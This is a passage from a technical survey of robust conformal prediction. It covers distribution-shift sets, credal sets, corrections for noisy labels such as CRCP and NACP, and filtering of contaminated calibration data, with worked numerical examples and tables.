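The experiments used new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedures. Over 20 random splits of the data, standard conformal sets covered an average of 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage under all three search strategies tried and were not much larger.

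Huber's model would have worked badly for the ImageNet shift. A fall from 90% to 80% requires a contamination fraction of at least 11%. Because this exceeds α = 0.1, prediction sets would have to contain every label to guarantee 90% coverage for every contaminating distribution Q.

In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues used nine regression data sets and reweighted the test points along the direction in which the inputs varied most. With ρ fixed at 0.01, average coverage exceeded the 95% target on five data sets where the standard method fell short. The reported divergences for these five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all larger than ρ. The theorem therefore did not guarantee this coverage, and the method probably still worked because the scores shifted less than the inputs did.

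*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for guarding against the worst joint shift of inputs and outcomes without distinguishing changes in the mix of inputs from changes in the relationship between input and outcome. Treating these separately can give more efficient prediction sets.

### Small displacements of every point

A contamination fraction poorly describes changes that shift every record slightly, whether they come from an attack or from a network in which every sensor drifts by a tenth of a degree. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both these small shifts and larger faults. Their set of possible test distributions is a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with two parameters, a local radius (written h here) that limits the small shifts and a fraction ε of points that may change arbitrarily.

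They show that a test law belongs to the ball exactly when a clean point Z can be turned into a test point as follows:

- With probability at least 1 − ε, the test point is Z + N, where the displacement N has length at most h.
- Otherwise, the test point is C, which may have any distribution.

The displacement, the replacement and the choice between them may all depend on Z. When h = 0, the ball is the total variation ball of radius ε. Huber's model is the special case where N = 0 and the choice of which points to replace does not depend on Z.

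If the score changes by at most k times the displacement of a data point, a local radius of h in the data becomes at most kh in the scores. For the absolute error, a shift of h in the reading alone changes the score by at most h. Taking h as the radius in the scores, and writing F_P for the distribution function of the clean scores, Aolaritei and colleagues derive two exact formulas:

worst-case quantile at level β = (clean quantile at level β + ε) + h

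worst-case coverage with margin q = F_P(q − h) − ε

The first holds when β + ε < 1, and the second holds when its result is not negative. With a drift of up to 0.1 degrees and a replaced fraction of 5%, the worst-case coverage of the city's 1.64-degree margin is 82.8%. To guarantee 90% coverage, the engineer adds 0.1 to the clean quantile at level 0.95, which is 1.96, for a margin of 2.06 degrees. The sets again become trivial once ε reaches α.

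With a finite calibration set, using the empirical quantile at level 1 − α + ε guarantees coverage of at least ⌈n(1−α+ε)⌉/(n+1) − ε. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 89.9%, just below the 90% target. Aolaritei and colleagues correct the shortfall with a slightly higher level, which selects rank 952, though rank 951 is enough because 951/1,001 − 0.05 is just above 0.90.

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, with a target coverage of 90% and 30 random splits into calibration and test data. The calibration images were clean. The test images had random noise between −u and u added to every pixel, and a fraction p of their labels were replaced with a neighbouring label. The three settings were p = 1% with u = 0.25, p = 2.5% with u = 0.5, and p = 5% with u = 1.

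Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as p and u increased. The Lévy–Prokhorov method and a χ² version of Cauchois and colleagues' method maintained valid coverage. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were significantly smaller on MNIST.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Aolaritei and colleagues set ε = p, which follows from the theory, but set the local radius for the scores to 2u because estimates of k gave a very loose bound. They did not prove that 2u limits the change in score, although it worked in these experiments. They also tuned the χ² radius by trial for each setting and found coverage very sensitive to it, so some of the difference in set size may come from imperfect tuning.

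The score was the negative logarithm of a label's predicted probability, so when the method added 2 to the cut-off at u = 1, it admitted labels with probabilities about seven times lower than before.

The third data set, iWildCam, contains wildlife camera images with a real distribution shift. The calibration images came from the same camera positions as the training images, and the test images came from new ones. Aolaritei and colleagues varied the local radius from 0 to 2 and ε from 0 to 0.02. At the settings that gave 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Finding these settings required the labels of the test images, which an analyst would not have at deployment. Aolaritei and colleagues leave the automatic choice of the radius and ε to future work.

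### Contamination sets as credal sets

Researchers in imprecise probability start from the set of possible laws itself. They call a set of probability distributions that an analyst considers possible a credal set, and they describe an event by its lower and upper probabilities, the smallest and largest values that any member of the set gives it. For the set of all mixtures (1−ε)P + εQ with P and ε fixed, these are

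lower probability of A = (1 − ε)P(A)

upper probability of A = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε

for any event A that is neither impossible nor certain. Both are 1 for a certain event. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) also calls this model the linear-vacuous mixture, because it combines an ordinary probability with a "vacuous" one that gives zero to everything except the certain event.

*Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) notes that the lower probability determines the whole set of contaminated distributions. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a version of this for contamination in future data. A law R is a Huber mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, for some distribution Q, exactly when R(A) ≥ (1−ε)P(A) for every event A. Every mixture satisfies this condition because εQ(A) is never negative. Conversely, if R satisfies it, then (R − (1−ε)P)/ε is never negative and has total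 probability one, so it can serve as Q.

When there are finitely many labels, a credal set of this kind has corners, and every other member is an average of them. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the corners of the contamination set. In each one, Q puts all its probability on one label, so ten labels give ten corners. For a total variation ball, *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives K(K−1) corners for K labels, or 90 for ten labels. Each corner involves a pair of labels because the ball allows probability to move from any label to any other, while Huber's model removes it from all labels in proportion to their probabilities.

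An analyst can also be unsure about P itself. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) gives an example with four candidate laws estimated from four training samples, each with its own contamination fraction. Under these laws, the probability of one outcome is between 0.1 and 0.4. Allowing for contamination gives a lower probability of 0.09 and an upper probability of 0.58.

To build a prediction set from a credal set, the analyst finds the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − α. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) calls this set an imprecise highest density set. Under Huber contamination, the lower probability of a set A is (1−ε)P(A), so A must satisfy P(A) ≥ (1−α)/(1−ε), which is again the engineer's corrected level.

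Suppose a weather model gives probabilities of 0.80 for dry weather, 0.12 for rain, 0.05 for sleet and 0.03 for snow. Without contamination, dry weather and rain form a 90% set because their total probability is 0.92. With ε = 0.05, their lower probability is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is below 0.90. Adding sleet raises it to 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92, so the three labels form a 90% set. With ε = 0.08, the lower probability of those three labels is only 0.89, so the set must also include snow.

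This construction takes the model's probabilities as the clean law P. *Conformalized Credal Regions* warns that the guarantee holds for every law in the credal set but does not ensure that the set contains the true law. If the weather model is wrong about P, allowing for Q does not correct the error. Conformal prediction does not need the model's probabilities to be correct, because it calibrates on observed outcomes.

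The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) shows that, for a fixed score, full conformal prediction returns the same region as the imprecise highest density set of a credal set computed from the data. That credal set represents uncertainty about the distribution that generated the observed data. It does not account for a Q that appears only after deployment, so the engineer still needs the stricter level.

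## Noisy labels

Often the inputs in a data set are correct and only the recorded outcomes are wrong. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023) cites an analysis of ten heavily used data sets in which an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong, with 6% wrong in ImageNet. Such errors are a form of Huber contamination but have more structure than the general model. An analyst who knows the error rates can estimate how much the errors have inflated the prediction sets and shrink the sets accordingly.

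### A contamination model for labels

Suppose that volunteers label pictures from the city's weather cameras as dry, rain or snow, and the official wants prediction sets for the actual weather. The recorded label is the true one with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it is a random draw from a corrupting distribution. The draw can match the true label by chance, so the share of wrong labels is less than ε. If the draw is uniform over K labels, this share is ε(K−1)/K, which is 20% for three labels and ε = 0.3.

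In Huber's terms, Q is the distribution of genuine pictures with randomly drawn labels, so the multiplicative bound and the corrected level α(1−ε) still apply. Clarkson and colleagues also assume that, among pictures with the same true label, label errors are unrelated to the picture. Under this assumption, a blurred picture of rain is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

This assumption helps because the analyst can compute a score for every possible label of a calibration picture, including labels that nobody recorded. If replacement labels are uniform, the probability that one of them lies in the prediction set is the average set size divided by K. For any cut-off q, then,

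noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × clean coverage + ε × (average set size)/K,

where noisy coverage is the share of recorded labels that lie in their sets. Only clean coverage is unobserved, so the analyst can solve for it:

clean coverage = [noisy coverage − ε × (average set size)/K]/(1 − ε).

In Huber's general model, the unknown F_Q(q) takes the place of the set-size term, and the equation has two unknowns.

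### When prediction sets become too large or too small

The formula also implies that uniform noise pushes clean coverage above 1 − α exactly when the sets contain the true label more often than they contain a label picked at random. This holds for any useful classifier.

For other kinds of label noise, Clarkson and colleagues give a sufficient condition, the counterpart of stochastic dominance in regression. For every true label i, every other label c and every cut-off q,

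Pr(S(X, c) ≤ q | Y = i) ≤ Pr(S(X, i) ≤ q | Y = i).

Under this condition, standard conformal sets cover the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The condition can hold even if the classifier is wrong about individual pictures, because it compares scores over all pictures with true label i.

Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that coverage holds in classification and regression when the noise is dispersive, meaning that it makes outcomes more variable. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. When they calibrated on one person's label per image, which differed from the majority vote for about 5% of images, coverage of the majority vote rose from 90% to about 93%. In a regression test, they predicted the average rating that about 200 people gave to a photograph.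 Calibrating on the average of only ten ratings made the intervals wider than necessary.

In their simulations with ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, uniform errors raised coverage to about 94%, but changing labels from the rarest class to the most common one lowered it below the 90% target.

With this second kind of error, coverage can fall below the bound for Huber contamination. Suppose that 5% of medical scans are abnormal and annotators mark all the abnormal ones as normal. The prediction sets for these scans may contain "normal" but not "abnormal". If the sets for all scans contain 90% of the recorded labels, including all of the wrong ones, they contain only 85% of the true labels. Huber's model with ε = 0.05 would guarantee 89.5%, but it requires every scan to have the same chance of a replaced label, and here the errors remove the entire abnormal class from the recorded labels.

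In regression, Einbinder and colleagues found under-coverage when the noise pulled outcomes towards their mean, which makes calibration errors too small. Noise that could only raise outcomes also reduced coverage, but not when they trained the model on clean data. They prove that no general guarantee is possible, because any noise that changes the labels' distribution lowers coverage below its clean value for some score function. They still consider standard conformal prediction safe in most practical settings.

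### How CRCP removes the excess

Clarkson and colleagues' Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction (CRCP) estimates the excess coverage and lowers the cut-off to make the sets smaller. The calculation below uses the weather pictures, with three equally common labels, uniform noise and ε = 0.3.

1. Write down the noise matrix, which gives the probability of each true label for each recorded label.

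| | Recorded dry | Recorded rain | Recorded snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truly rain | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Truly snow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

2. Invert the matrix. In general, uniform noise has the matrix (1−ε)I + (ε/K)J, where I is the identity matrix and J contains only ones. Its inverse is I/(1−ε) − εJ/(K(1−ε)). Here the inverse has 9/7 on the diagonal and −1/7 everywhere else.

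3. For a trial cut-off q, find how often the score for each label is at most q, separately for each recorded label. Suppose that the score for rain is at most q in 90% of pictures recorded as rain, and in 62% of those recorded as dry or as snow.

4. Use the inverse to recover the corresponding share for pictures that truly show rain: (9/7) × 0.90 − (1/7) × 0.62 − (1/7) × 0.62 = 0.98.

5. Average these shares over the true labels and subtract noisy coverage. If dry and snow have the same figures as rain, clean coverage is 98%, noisy coverage is 90%, and the estimated excess ĝ(q) is 8 percentage points.

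6. Choose the smallest rank i for which i/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α − ĝ(S(i)) + C, where S(i) is the i-th smallest calibration score and C is an allowance for sampling error in the estimated excess.

The method re-estimates the excess at every rank because the excess changes as the sets shrink. With 10,000 calibration pictures, the standard rank for 90% sets is 9,001 and the allowance C is about 1.8 points. If the estimated excess has grown to 10.8 points at rank 8,100, that rank satisfies the condition, because 81.0% plus 10.8 points is 91.8%, which is the 90% target plus C.

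For uniform noise and equally common labels, summing the terms in Clarkson and colleagues' theorem gives

C ≈ [2ε(K − 1)/(K(1 − ε))] × √(πK/n).

The paper's worked example omits the factor 2(K−1)/K, which equals 1 only for two labels. For five labels, the printed allowance is too small by a factor of 1.6.

### Simulated labels and CIFAR-10N

Clarkson and colleagues tested CRCP on simulated data with five equally common classes. They used 10,000 points each for training, calibration and testing, added uniform noise to the training and calibration labels, and repeated each setting 25 times. They compared it with Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction (NACP), from Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya's *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025). The table shows coverage of the true labels and average set size for a logistic regression classifier, with a coverage target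 of 90%.

| ε | Standard method | CRCP | NACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1%, 1.79 labels | 90.1%, 1.79 | 99.2%, 3.14 |
| 0.05 | 92.7%, 2.00 | 90.5%, 1.85 | 99.3%, 3.35 |
| 0.2 | 98.1%, 2.88 | 91.9%, 2.00 | 98.1%, 2.91 |
| 0.4 | 99.4%, 3.81 | 95.0%, 2.38 | 96.1%, 2.55 |
| 0.6 | 99.6%, 4.18 | 99.5%, 4.13 | 94.9%, 2.49 |

The set-size formula reproduces the results for the standard method. At ε = 0.2, it gives (0.9 − 0.2 × 2.88/5)/0.8, or 98.1%, which matches the measured value. CRCP removed most of the excess coverage at this ε, and the allowance of 1.6 points accounts for most of what remained. At ε = 0.6, the allowance rises to 9.5 points, so CRCP must target 99.5% coverage and gains almost nothing.

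The NACP column is harder to interpret. Clarkson and colleagues describe a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, NACP's coverage deviates from 1 − α by at most √(ln(4/γ)/(2nh²)), where h = (1−ε)/(1+ε). For clean labels and γ = 0.05, this limit is 1.5 percentage points, yet NACP covered 99.2%. The limit also grows with noise, while the measured excess coverage shrank. These results probably reflect the implementation or the choice of score more than the method itself.

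By these formulas, NACP does better when there are many classes, because its limit does not depend on K. With 100 classes, ε = 0.2 and 10,000 calibration points, CRCP's allowance is 8.8 points and NACP's limit is 2.2. Clarkson and colleagues report that Penso and colleagues' own experiments showed the same pattern, with CRCP better for few classes and NACP better for many.

CIFAR-10N provides a test with real human errors. Three crowd workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the data set combines their answers in several ways. The "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one. Clarkson and colleagues trained a neural network on each version, calibrated on 10,000 of the noisy labels and tested on 5,000 images with clean labels.

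| Labels used | Share wrong | Standard method | CRCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 90.0%, 1.51 labels | 90.9%, 1.51 |
| Majority vote | 9% | 94.0%, 2.00 | 89.9%, 1.55 |
| First worker | 17% | 97.3%, 3.00 | 90.2%, 1.67 |
| Worst | 40% | 99.0%, 5.47 | 91.7%, 2.19 |

With the worst labels, CRCP reduced the average prediction set size from more than five of the ten classes to about two. Selecting the worst label probably concentrates errors on difficult images, which would violate the assumption that errors are unrelated to the image. Coverage nevertheless stayed above the target.

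These errors were far from uniform. If the standard sets contained 90% of the recorded labels and 99% of the correct ones, they must have contained about 77% of the wrong ones, whereas a set of that size would contain a wrong label picked at random only half the time. People evidently confuse classes that the network also treats as similar. Assuming uniform noise would give an estimated clean coverage of 118%, which is impossible, so the correction requires the full matrix.

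### Other corrections and what they assume

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) introduced this kind of correction earlier. Its method also assumes that errors depend only on the true label, but it targets label-conditional coverage, meaning coverage of at least 1 − α of the cases in each true class. The official would then have 90% coverage for snow as well as for all weather combined. This stronger guarantee needs enough data for every class, because the sampling allowance depends on the size of the smallest class.

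Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, return to marginal coverage for this reason. They tested their method on BigEarthNet satellite images grouped into six classes. The most common class made up about 69% of the images and the rarest about 0.1%, so even their largest calibration set, with 19,500 images, would contain only about 20 of the rarest class. Label-conditional prediction sets were much larger than standard ones, while the marginal method reached 90% coverage with smaller sets than the standard method.

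| Method | Noise it assumes | Coverage it targets | Sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesia and colleagues | Known matrix, or a confidence region for its inverse | Each true class | Depends on the smallest class |
| CRCP | Known matrix and label frequencies | Marginal | Grows like √K for uniform noise |
| NACP | Uniform noise with known ε | Marginal | Does not depend on K |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | Known matrix | Marginal | Shrinks like 1/√n; may grow with K |

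In 2024, Penso and Goldberger instead changed the score itself to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that such a score could be combined with their correction. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) extends NACP to a general noise matrix, but finds that the theoretical allowance then makes the sets too large, especially with many classes. In the paper's experiments, the method reached the required coverage without the allowance.

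The allowances also differ in whether they account for choosing the rank after seeing the scores. CRCP chooses it this way, but its proof treats the rank as fixed in advance. Sesia et al. and Bortolotti et al. account for the choice by adding a term c(n). This term is the average, over calibration samples, of the largest amount by which the share of scores up to any rank exceeds its true probability. It is about 0.63/√n, or 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 calibration scores.

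Bortolotti and colleagues state that c(n) alone is a sufficient allowance for uniform noise, whatever ε and K are, but it is too small when the noise is heavy. With two labels, a perfect classifier and ε = 0.8, 60% of the recorded labels are correct. At a cut-off where each set contains one label, the estimate of clean coverage is (noisy coverage − 0.4)/0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in the noisy coverage by five. If underestimates count as zero, the average error is about 0.98/√n, already more than c(n). Their experiments with uniform and nearly uniform noise used much lower noise levels, at which the problem may not appear.

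### Selecting candidates with noisy responses

Sometimes the aim is to choose promising cases from a large pool, such as compounds whose biological activity exceeds a threshold c. Conformalized selection does this while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of chosen cases that fail the criterion. It gives each candidate a p-value,

p = [1 + number of calibration cases with V(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) < V(X, c)]/(n + 1),

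where V could be the response minus its prediction. A small p-value indicates that the candidate probably exceeds c. The procedure then selects the candidates with the smallest p-values, using a cut-off that accounts for the number of candidates tested.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, show that noise that increases the calibration scores makes prediction sets safer but causes more false selections. If laboratory measurements are too high, for example, the calibration scores are too large, so fewer of them lie below V(X, c) and the p-values become too small.

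In a simulation with 1,000 calibration cases and 100 candidates, Yu and colleagues added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the calibration responses. Noise with a mean of +0.5 sharply increased the false discovery rate. With a mean of zero, the rate stayed under control, but the procedure lost more than 20% of its power, the share of suitable candidates that it finds. They also studied a related procedure that selects cases whose predicted class is correct, and found that randomly replacing 5% to 15% of the calibration labels made it too conservative.

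Robust Conformalized Selection corrects for noisy labels by grouping cases by predicted class and using the noise model to estimate the number of false selections in each group. It controls the false discovery rate in the limit of large samples, whereas the original selection method has a finite-sample guarantee for clean data.

### Where the noise matrix comes from

These corrections require the noise matrix, but an analyst who estimates it by comparing noisy labels with clean ones already has clean labels and could calibrate on those directly. Clarkson and colleagues concede that a known noise level is not very realistic, and they obtained their own matrix for CIFAR-10N by comparing its noisy labels with clean ones.

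A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose the analyst has 500 cases with both clean and noisy labels. Calibrating on the 500 clean labels gives coverage with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points across calibration sets. In the five-class simulation with ε = 0.2, estimating ε from the same 500 cases also makes clean coverage uncertain by about 1.3 points, even before counting sampling error in the noisy data. The noisy labels therefore don't improve precision. At ε = 0.05, the uncertainty from estimating ε is only about 0.6 points, so a large noisy data set can help.

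In some applications the noise matrix is known by design. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) considers labels that are deliberately randomised to protect privacy. For instance, each person might report a random label with a set probability. The analyst then knows the matrix exactly without seeing any true label.

The matrix may also come from another data set. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that estimating it requires only pairs of true and noisy labels, not the inputs. They suggest that error rates from BigEarthNet, which has both original and corrected labels, could be applied to other satellite collections labelled in the same way. This works only if the labelling errors are alike, which the analyst cannot check without clean labels in the new collection.

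If the matrix is uncertain, Sesia and colleagues replace it with a confidence region for its inverse, estimated from separate data. Their guarantee accounts for the probability that the region misses the true matrix. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the prediction sets larger.

When only an upper limit on ε is available, Clarkson and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of using it to calculate the allowance C. This makes the allowance large enough, but using the same limit to estimate the excess is unsafe. In the weather example, where the true ε is 0.3, clean coverage at rank 8,100 is 91.8%. An analyst who assumed ε = 0.35 would estimate it at 94.6% and lower the cut-off too far. Overestimating ε can therefore cause under-coverage, unlike with Huber's correction. The analyst should estimate the excess from a lower limit on ε and the allowance from an upper limit.

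*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* notes that the noise matrix can also be estimated from noisy labels during training. This requires further assumptions, because when similar pictures have different labels, some labels may be wrong, or the weather may be hard to predict from a picture. In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) build on a method that uses privileged information, meaning features available during training but not for new cases, such as which volunteer labelled a picture. This approach needs no noise matrix, but the features must explain the errors.

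## Removing suspected outliers

The corrections for noisy labels need a model of how the errors arise. A simpler response to contamination is to discard suspicious calibration points and calibrate on the rest. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) analyses this practice under Huber contamination and shows that the result depends on which points the filter removes as well as on the contamination fraction.

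### What remains after filtering

A filter gives each calibration point an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the point looks, and keeps the points whose anomaly score is below a fixed threshold. Write p_c for the probability that a clean point passes the filter and p_d for the probability that a contaminated one does. A calibration point is clean and passes with probability (1−ε)p_c, and it is contaminated and passes with probability εp_d. The contamination fraction among the remaining points is therefore

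εp_d / ((1−ε)p_c + εp_d).

Suppose 5% of the city's calibration records come from damaged sensors, which usually have a low battery voltage. The city discards all low-voltage records, which keeps 95% of the clean records and 5% of the faulty ones. The remaining contamination fraction is 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.3%. If damage is unrelated to voltage, so that p_c and p_d are both 0.95, the city loses 5% of its records and the contamination fraction stays at 0.0475/0.95 = 5%.

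Even a filter that removes every faulty record does not give the official a sample from P. The remaining points follow the contaminated law conditional on passing the filter, which Wang calls the retained law. The rank argument guarantees coverage for a new record that has also passed the filter, but the official wants to cover all readings from working sensors, including those with weak batteries.

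The city must also choose the threshold without looking at the calibration data, because otherwise the remaining points are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Wang gives a weaker guarantee for an analyst who tries several thresholds on the same data. With ten thresholds, 1,000 remaining points and 95% confidence, the coverage bound is a further 5.5 percentage points lower.

### The cost of discarding clean points

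A filter can reduce coverage even when there is no contamination. Let F_keep(x) be the probability that a clean point's score is at most x, given that the point passes the filter. Since F_keep(x) is the probability that a clean point passes and has a score of at most x, divided by p_c,

F_keep(x) − F_P(x) = Cov(score ≤ x, point passes)/p_c,

where the covariance is between two indicators, each equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, for points from P. It is positive when the points that pass tend to have smaller errors than the points that don't. The margin q is then too small. Write Δ for the largest value of this difference over all x, or zero if the difference is never positive. Filtering clean data lowers the coverage guarantee by at most Δ, and Δ never exceeds the share of clean points discarded.

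Filtering on the errors themselves lowers coverage the most. If the official discards the largest 5% of errors from a large, clean calibration set, coverage falls to 85.5%, the same as when an adversary deletes them. If 5% of the records come from silent sensors, whose errors are zero, the largest errors are all genuine, and discarding the top 5% reduces clean coverage from 89.5% to 84.7%.

Wang therefore prefers filters that use only the inputs. For such a filter, Δ is zero if the model's predictions are correct on average for every input and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. If the predictions are off by at most η, and the absolute noise has a density of at most M, then Δ is at most 2Mη. But the condition on the noise often fails. For example, temperature forecasts tend to be worse in unusual weather, so a filter that discards unusual weather also discards large errors.

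Classical regression has the same problem. *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (2017) examines confidence intervals computed after an analyst removes outliers without accounting for the removal. These intervals reached 95% coverage when the outlier was obvious, but fell short as it became harder to distinguish from the other data. The paper's corrected intervals allow for the possibility that the removed point was genuine.

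### Experiments with and without separation

In Wang's main experiment, the clean inputs were standard normal, and the outcome equalled the input plus noise that grew with the input's distance from zero. Contaminated inputs were centred at 6, and their outcomes lay almost exactly on the regression line, so their errors were close to zero. The contamination fraction was 0.2, the target coverage was 90%, and each of the 100 repetitions used 320 calibration points. Wang fitted the prediction model and the anomaly score on separate clean data. With only one input variable, the score ranks points by their distance from the centre of the clean inputs.

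| Calibration data | Clean points kept | Limit Δ on the loss from discarding clean points | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0 | 87.09% |
| Strictest filter | 94.9% | 1.37 points | 88.57% |
| Middle filter | 97.5% | 0.75 points | 89.14% |
| Mildest filter | 99.0% | 0.36 points | 89.50% |
| Clean data only | 100% | 0 | 89.84% |

The mildest filter worked best. All three filters let through fewer than three in 10,000 contaminated points, so a stricter threshold had almost no contamination left to remove. It only discarded more clean points far from the centre, where the noise was largest.

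Filtering didn't help when clean and contaminated inputs had similar distributions. In a run with 800 calibration points and ε = 0.2, the filter kept 94.2% of the clean points and 94.3% of the contaminated ones, so the contamination fraction stayed at 20%. Coverage was 87.54%, close to the lowest that Huber contamination of this size can cause without a filter.

Wang also used data from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict whether people were employed. California was the clean population. Records from Texas, New York, Florida or an equal mixture of the three made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the calibration data. Across these 12 combinations, removing suspected outliers with any of three common anomaly scores changed average coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points. For the mixture, this filtering kept about 95% of both the California records and the out-of-state records.

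This agrees with the formula but is weak evidence about whether filtering can correct coverage, because almost no correction was needed. With 20% of the records from the three other states, coverage without filtering was already 90.06%. Removing every out-of-state record, which requires knowing where each one came from, raised it only to 90.15%.

The main experiment also relied on clean data that could have been used for calibration. Wang compared uses for 32 to 512 clean census records. Calibrating on them directly gave average coverage between 89.7% and 91.7%. Using them to choose a filter did not lead to filtering in any repetition, because no candidate filter met the coverage requirement with enough certainty.

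### How informative the diagnostic is

Wang combines the two costs in a lower bound on clean coverage, intended as a diagnostic for proposed filters. Write ε′ for the contamination fraction after filtering, and D for the largest amount by which the distribution function of the remaining contaminated scores exceeds F_P. The bound is

1 − α − (1−ε′)Δ − ε′D.

If D is unknown, the analyst has to set it to one. For the unfiltered data in the main experiment, the bound is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 70%, far below the observed 87.09%. The multiplicative bound of Barber and colleagues, which requires no information about D, is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 87.5%. The observed figure is about two standard errors below this, probably by chance, since calibration on clean data also averaged slightly less than its guaranteed 90%.

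The loose bound makes filtering look much more valuable than it is. The mildest filter raises the diagnostic by 19.6 percentage points, from 70% to 89.6%, but raises actual coverage by only 2.4 points.

The multiplicative bound can replace the loose part of the diagnostic. The remaining points are a Huber mixture with contamination fraction ε′, whose clean part consists of the clean points that pass the filter. For a new clean point that also passes, coverage is at least 1 − α/(1−ε′). Extending this to all clean points costs at most Δ, so

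clean coverage ≥ 1 − α/(1−ε′) − Δ.

The table applies this combined bound, which is not in Wang's paper, to an experiment in which Wang moved the contaminated inputs gradually away from the clean ones. The experiment had ε = 0.3 and 800 calibration points. The first row uses no filter. In the other rows, Wang's figures imply that Δ is about 0.42 percentage points.

| Separation of the inputs | Contaminated points kept | Remaining fraction ε′ | Observed coverage | Wang's bound | Combined bound |
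|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0% | 85.93% | 65.55% | 85.71% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 28.4% | 86.35% | 66.62% | 85.61% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 17.5% | 88.06% | 75.50% | 87.46% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 90.13% | 89.34% | 89.55% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.15% | 89.58% | 89.58% |

The combined bound is within one percentage point of the observed coverage in every row. Wang's bound is off by about 20 points when the filter separates the two groups poorly, which is when an analyst most needs to know how much harm remains.

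The diagnostic is more useful for ranking filters. Wang compared 1,440 pairs of candidate procedures. The simulations could distinguish the two procedures in 843 pairs, and the diagnostic ranked 97% of those pairs correctly. However, both bounds require p_c, p_d and Δ. Wang could calculate them because the simulated distributions were known, but an analyst needs outside information, such as an audit with clean data.

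### Filtering or a stricter miscoverage level

If the analyst knows an upper limit on ε, calibrating at α(1−ε), with ε set to that limit, guarantees clean coverage of at least 1 − α for every Q. This follows from the multiplicative bound of Barber and colleagues. No filter gives such a guarantee without further assumptions. In Wang's main experiment, the level would be 0.08, which selects the score of rank 296 instead of 289. If all contaminated errors lie below the margin, clean coverage is 90.3%, higher than with any of the filters.

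A filter can still produce shorter intervals. The table compares the two approaches for the city's 90% intervals, with ε = 0.05 and a large calibration set. The voltage filter keeps 95% of clean records and 5% of faulty ones. We assume that voltage is unrelated to error size among working sensors and among faulty ones.

| Procedure | Silent sensors: coverage, length | Sensors 20 degrees too high: coverage, length |
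|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.5%, 3.24 degrees | 94.7%, 3.88 degrees |
| Level 0.095 | 90.0%, 3.29 | 95.3%, 3.97 |
| Voltage filter | 89.97%, 3.29 | 90.2%, 3.31 |
| Voltage filter and level 0.095 | 90.5%, 3.34 | 90.8%, 3.36 |

When the faults have large errors, the filter removes most of the intervals' excess length, whereas the stricter level makes them even longer. The filter adds almost nothing to the stricter level when the errors are small.

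Combining the two methods is safe under weaker assumptions than filtering alone. If the filter keeps contaminated points no more often than clean ones, ε′ is at most ε, so the level α(1−ε) is still strict enough and the official needs to worry only about Δ.

A filter that separates the two groups also raises the breakdown point, although the stricter level lowers it slightly. With the voltage filter, ε′ reaches 0.1 only when 68% of the original records are faulty.

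A filter based on inputs can't find contaminated points if only their outcomes are wrong. Wang tested this case with corrupted outcomes whose errors were large. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.3, coverage without filtering rose from 97.2% to 100% and average interval length rose from 2.7 to 7.9. Filtering on the errors might shorten such intervals, but it risks removing genuine large errors.

A correction designed for wrong labels can help here. In a census experiment with 20% label contamination and a known noise mechanism, Wang found that Clarkson and colleagues' method, CRCP, reduced coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and the average prediction set size from 1.54 labels to 1.47.

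### Outlier tests with contaminated reference data

Some analysts want to detect outliers instead of predicting outcomes. A bank, for instance, may compare each new transaction with a reference set of legitimate ones. Conformal outlier detection gives the new transaction a p-value,

p = [1 + number of reference scores at least as large as the new score]/(n + 1),

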